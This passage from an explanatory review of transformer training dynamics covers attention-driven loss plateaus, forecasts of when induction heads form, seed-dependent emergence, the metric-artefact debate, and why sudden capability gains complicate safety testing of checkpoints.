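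Both rates contain the factor $1/(T\sqrt d)$, so the plateau's length should be roughly proportional to $T\sqrt d$. In simulations of the simplified model, Zucchet and colleagues found a length of about $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, very close to this prediction. Doubling the sequence length or quadrupling the dimension therefore roughly doubles the length of the plateau.

The exact formula does not carry over to ordinary transformers. In a two-layer transformer, with the relevant vector marked but placed at random, the plateau grew as $T^{0.80}d^{1.29}$. The exponents also depended on the optimiser and on whether the relevant position was fixed. But longer sequences and higher dimensions still lengthened the plateau.

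Length had a much stronger effect in a task that requires an induction head, where the model sees pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them. The time to learn grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the effect is stronger because the model must learn two attention patterns together, but they did not test this.

### How repetition helps

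Repeating the relevant information within a sequence can shorten the plateau. If the relevant vector appears *B* times, it starts with *B* times as much attention, and the predicted plateau is *B* times shorter.

The other way is to use the same vector as the relevant one in many sequences. If this happens with probability *p*, theory predicts a plateau proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

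With *d* = 64 and *p* = 0.5, the plateau is about a quarter of its usual length. The output weights quickly learn to handle the repeated vector, which gives attention a useful signal earlier. Better attention then helps the model learn to handle the other vectors.

In the symbol-recall task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast, even when the test sequences contained no repetition. Too much repetition led to overfitting. For example, if the symbol to look up appears several times, the model can often succeed by choosing the most frequent partner, but this shortcut fails when nothing repeats.

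### Which part is the bottleneck?

One result from the matrix study seems to contradict the idea that attention is the bottleneck. When Gopalani and colleagues copied the final attention weights into the model from step 4,000, its error on hidden entries was 0.2246, no better than before. In the moving-sum task, though, starting with the right attention removed the plateau.

The main difference is that the matrix model received no further training after the transplant, so its later layers could still only copy. In the moving-sum experiment, the later layers were trained with the right attention in place and could learn to use it. That experiment also kept the final embeddings. The transplanted matrix heads received position embeddings that were not yet grouped by column, so they may not have produced the right attention maps at all.

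*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) shows more directly how later layers can keep progress in earlier layers from lowering the loss. Freezing a network's later layers partway through training stopped the loss from falling, even though the first layer kept learning useful features. Unfreezing the later layers made the loss fall again.

Retraining one part of the matrix model at a time, with everything else fixed at its final values, gives a fairer comparison with the moving-sum result:

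| Part trained from scratch | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| MLP layers | No plateau |
| Number embeddings | No plateau |
| Attention layers | Plateau, then a drop earlier than in normal training |
| Position embeddings | Longest plateau, with a drop just before step 40,000 |

Both studies found that the MLP layers learn without a plateau once attention works, while attention learns abruptly even when the MLP layers are ready. The result for position embeddings suggests that the bottleneck in the matrix task is somewhat broader and involves learning where to find the relevant information. It also shows that fixing most of a model at its final values can slow learning, since the loss dropped earlier in normal training, at about step 15,000.

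This fits with the finding of Zucchet and colleagues that the output weights start learning first. For their model with *T* = 256 and *d* = 64, their fitted formula gives about 2,800 time units for the loss to fall to a fifth of its starting value when both attention and the output weights have to learn. Solving their equations with attention correct from the start gives about 50 units, with no plateau. Starting with correct output weights instead gives about 275 units, but the plateau remains, and the loss has fallen by only about 1% halfway through that time.

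Attention is also the last part to finish training. After the loss drops, the output weights stay close to the best values for the current attention, and further progress depends on attention becoming more concentrated. Attention concentrates more slowly as α approaches 1.

### Theory on what learns first

Several theoretical studies from 2026 find the same order near the start of training. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer with very small starting weights that predicts the next state of a random process. The embeddings and output weights change first, while attention barely changes. The model then approaches a saddle point where it predicts each state according to its overall frequency and ignores the current state. From there, only changes in attention grow, and they move the model away from the saddle point.

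At that saddle point, the embeddings of all tokens lie along a single line, an extreme version of the collapse in the moving-sum model. In the moving-sum model, though, the states became parallel only after the attention layer.

In models with several attention heads, the plateau can also depend on how the heads specialise. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained models to predict a token from several groups of earlier positions. All the heads first learned to attend to the most important group. Later, one head moved to the next group while the others compensated. The model learned each attention pattern together with the output weights that use it. When the heads in a simplified version started out identical, they could not diverge, and the model learned only the first pattern. *Understanding AI from the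 Inside* (2026) notes that the link between head specialisation and movement from one saddle point to the next is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the order of updates to attention and the output weights matters for one simple task, deciding whether a string contains a particular unknown symbol. The model can learn the task with one update to the output weights, then one to attention, then further training of the output weights. Updating attention once and then training only the output weights fails for at least one choice of symbol. Until the output weights favour the right symbol, the attention weights receive no information about which symbol is relevant.

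On five other tasks, they also tried training the output weights first. This worked about as well as ordinary training on four of them. On the fifth, where the model had to check that a string contained two particular symbols, it reached 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for ordinary training and 94% for training attention alone. That model had four heads with random output weights, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads may have favoured a correct symbol by chance, which would let attention start learning immediately. If so, the training order should matter less in models with many heads, but how many it would take is an open question.

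## Can sudden gains be predicted?

Researchers can predict sudden gains in a few well-understood cases. They can use two training settings to estimate when induction heads will form, and in small models they can also use an earlier change in attention to forecast this during a run. Forecasting is much less developed for the complex abilities that matter most for safety.

Developers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If a dangerous ability can appear between two checkpoints, a safe result on the earlier one gives little assurance about the later one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point and adds that, for the same reason, trends in small models are a poor guide to larger ones. With a reliable warning, developers could test more often or pause training before the ability appeared.

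### Timing from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences per training step) and the context length (the number of tokens per sequence). They tested for induction heads with repeated random sequences, as Olsson and colleagues had, and scored each head by its attention to the token it should copy. This score stays low, rises sharply and then levels off. They treated the start of the rise as the moment the head formed.

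They then fitted a formula to 35 models, including six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here *N* is the number of training tokens before induction heads form, *B* is the batch size, and *C* is the context length. For *B* = 16 and *C* = 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9, which multiply to about 46 million tokens. Each training step uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should form after about 2,800 steps.

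Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986. This makes the formula look more precise than it is, because both counts include the number of tokens per step, which varied several thousandfold between models. Predicting the number of steps is a harder test. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven, it explained 77–93% of the variation in steps, measured on a log scale. They also ran six settings with three seeds each, which allows a direct comparison:

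| Batch size | Context length | Steps from the formula | Average observed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula's predictions are off by up to 37% here, but they are still useful because the observed times differ 25-fold. Adding model size to the formula did not improve them.

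The training data determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on partly artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it each time. If either was too low, no induction heads formed. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When tokens recurred often but the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed.

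### Longer contexts can help or hurt

According to the formula, doubling the context length reduces the number of steps by about 35%, but the model processes 30% more tokens in total. Muşat and colleagues found the opposite effect on their artificial labelling task. They proved that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the number of item–label pairs in the context, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time.

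The square arises because untrained attention averages evenly over the context in each of two layers. With *N* pairs, the relevant item contributes about 1/*N* of each average. The signal for learning to match items passes through both averages, so it shrinks to about 1/*N*².

The two results differ because the model in the labelling task has to predict only the final label, so extra pairs add distractors but no extra predictions to learn from. A language model learns from its prediction at every position, so a longer context gives it more training signal per step. It also gives it more repeated pairs of tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues conclude that these two benefits outweigh the harder search. The change in timing seems to come from the extra training signal, because when they kept the context length fixed and increased the share of passages with repeated pairs, the heads became stronger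 but did not form significantly earlier.

### A warning from inside the run

The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Induction counted as learned once repeating a random sequence improved the model's predictions of it by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

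The warning signal was the attention score of the previous-token head, which induction heads rely on. The score crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the model learned induction. Runs crossed the threshold in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the drop in loss as it was happening.

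Howe used 15 runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the sudden gains in the other 15 runs all fell inside their windows. Always guessing step 6,500 would have been wrong by at most 900 steps, so the forecast improves precision modestly. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different language.

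Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. The next token depended partly on the previous token, so a previous-token head was useful even without induction. In ten runs where the model could not learn induction, the rule gave a false alarm every time. Raising the alarm only if the model had also started to get better at copying eliminated the false alarms in those runs. In ten runs where the model did learn induction, the combined rule had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

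Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the appearance of induction, so a fixed lead of 975 steps does not carry over to new settings. The ratio of the induction step to the alarm step was more stable. It was about 1.19 across 80 runs, and it stayed between 1.11 and 1.36 in all five runs at a new learning rate. For an alarm at step 5,000, that range predicts induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This window is four times as wide as the original one, but it does not have to be recalibrated for each learning rate.

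Some warning signals stop working when the training method changes. Howe combined several internal signals to predict grokking in image-classification networks, with a median lead of 10,400 steps. The forecast failed when an intervention held the overall size of the weights fixed, because it had relied on that size to avoid false alarms.

Howe also checked public language models with up to 1 billion parameters. The previous-token head formed before induction in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion training tokens had the head but could not yet copy. Pythia models of three sizes all learned induction between 1.07 and about 2.1 billion tokens, which supports the view of Aoyama and colleagues that model size has little effect on the timing. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia's settings, which is somewhat too early.

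### How much depends on chance

Some training runs never acquire an ability that others with identical settings do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between.

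The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. But someone who trains one model per size sees only one success or failure at each size, so the ability can seem to appear suddenly at a particular size. With a different seed, the jump might appear at another size or not at all. There was a real threshold at three layers, below which no model succeeded, but many runs well above it still failed.

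Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with about 500 million parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and continued training, using 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, some models scored near zero and others at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models near zero had not learned to answer in the required format, so the split is little evidence about reasoning or knowledge. The largest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 25% or higher with every seed.

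Chance also affects timing, as Baherwani and colleagues showed with their repeated-sequence task. They found the same variation between seeds on other simple tasks, such as continuing a pattern and working out which person a sentence refers to, and larger models again learned earlier. They counted a task as learned once the model ranked the correct next token highest. The earlier learning in larger models does not necessarily conflict with the finding that size has no effect on when induction heads form, because an induction head may be present long before it is strong enough to determine the model's top answer to a particular prompt.

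Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether the model had been missing the right attention patterns. They inserted the attention maps from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the maps of 16 heads recovered most of the gain in the probability of the correct token. On the repetition task, the model needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. They chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result may overstate how much these heads explain. The test also needs the later checkpoint, so it can't predict a jump, only explain it afterward.

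Their simplest artificial task shows how random the order of learning can be. A one-layer transformer receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. The loss fell in jumps as the model learned the outputs one after another, in an order that varied with the random seed. During one jump, two attention heads shifted from attending almost uniformly to focusing on the three correct inputs. As in their other artificial task, nudging attention towards the correct inputs removed the plateaus.

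Spreading the same model width over more heads also made this task easier. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has a separate chance of finding a useful pattern, so extra heads improve the odds that at least one does. This might explain why larger models tend to learn earlier, but the team did not test this explanation in language models.

### Does the metric create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric makes smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to receive any credit, and each digit is correct independently with probability *p*. It gets full credit with probability $p^{10}$:

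| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit can rise steadily while the score for fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models improved gradually at addition when the metric gave credit for partly correct sums. It also reported that other scientists thought this did not fully explain emergence. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the apparent emergence existed only because of the chosen metric.

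Continuous metrics do not always remove the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, started to improve only after overall training loss fell below a threshold. This was true for accuracy and for two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures squared errors in the predicted probabilities.

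Two replies from 2026 also use continuous measures. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. This jump is weaker evidence than it seems, because probability is an exponential function of loss. If the loss on a token fell steadily from 10 to 0, the token's probability would stay below 1% until the loss reached 4.6, then rise steeply.

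Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by using loss directly. On addition, they averaged the highest token loss in each answer over the test, and the runs still formed separate groups. On MMLU, the loss of the smaller Qwen model also split into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (*p* < 0.001). The choice of metric therefore cannot explain all the differences between successful and failed runs, though it explains some reported jumps.

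The objection has much less force against abrupt learning, because training loss is already a continuous measure.

### Small jumps under a smooth curve

Sudden gains can occur even when the loss curve is smooth. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at evenly spaced times, and each skill accounts for a thousandth of the reducible loss. Even if the model learns each skill in a single step, the total loss will look like it is declining steadily.

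Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find these small jumps. Looking at each example's loss separately is a start, but one example may need several skills learned at different times. POLCA therefore also splits each change in loss by direction in the space of the model's weights. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the main term is

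$$\langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss on *x* changes along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved along *b* between two checkpoints. A correction accounts for curvature. Summing these terms over training gives a loss curve for each example and direction, and the method groups examples whose curves fall at similar times.

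Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. POLCA also picked out the examples that require carrying a digit, a skill that didn't show up in the ordinary curves. POLCA doesn't need a list of skills in advance, but it needs checkpoints from after the jump, and a person still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

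### Knowing what to look for

To forecast an ability, researchers first have to name it and choose a way to measure it. Forecasts from internal signals also require them to know part of the mechanism. The studies that come closest to forecasting cover simple abilities and fairly small models:

| Study | What researchers need | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | A test for induction heads; many earlier runs to fit the formula | 350 million parameters trained; 6.9 billion analysed |
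| Howe | A known early part of the circuit; runs to set the forecast window | Two layers trained; 1 billion parameters analysed |
| Zhao and colleagues | A test of the ability; many seeds | 1.5 billion parameters, partly retrained |
| Baherwani and colleagues | A prompt with a known answer; the later checkpoint | 410 million parameters |

These requirements are hard to meet for a dangerous ability in a leading model. Howe notes that developers usually have only one run at that scale and no comparison runs in which the ability cannot develop. Without such runs, they cannot measure how often a signal gives false alarms. For most worrying abilities, researchers also do not know what changes inside the model first.

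Researchers can use fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) to forecast a sudden gain without knowing the mechanism behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that fine-tunes small models on the task with varying amounts of data, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. Researchers can then use the trend to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. They must still choose the right task, and the method predicts how large a model must be, but not when during a training run the ability will appear.

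The same survey found that in nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs, researchers identified the signal in a finished model and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they cover only induction. The survey also proposes a procedure for live training runs, in which researchers set limits for a signal in advance, monitor it, change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint if the signal crosses a limit, and then test again. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but nobody has published a complete system at scale.
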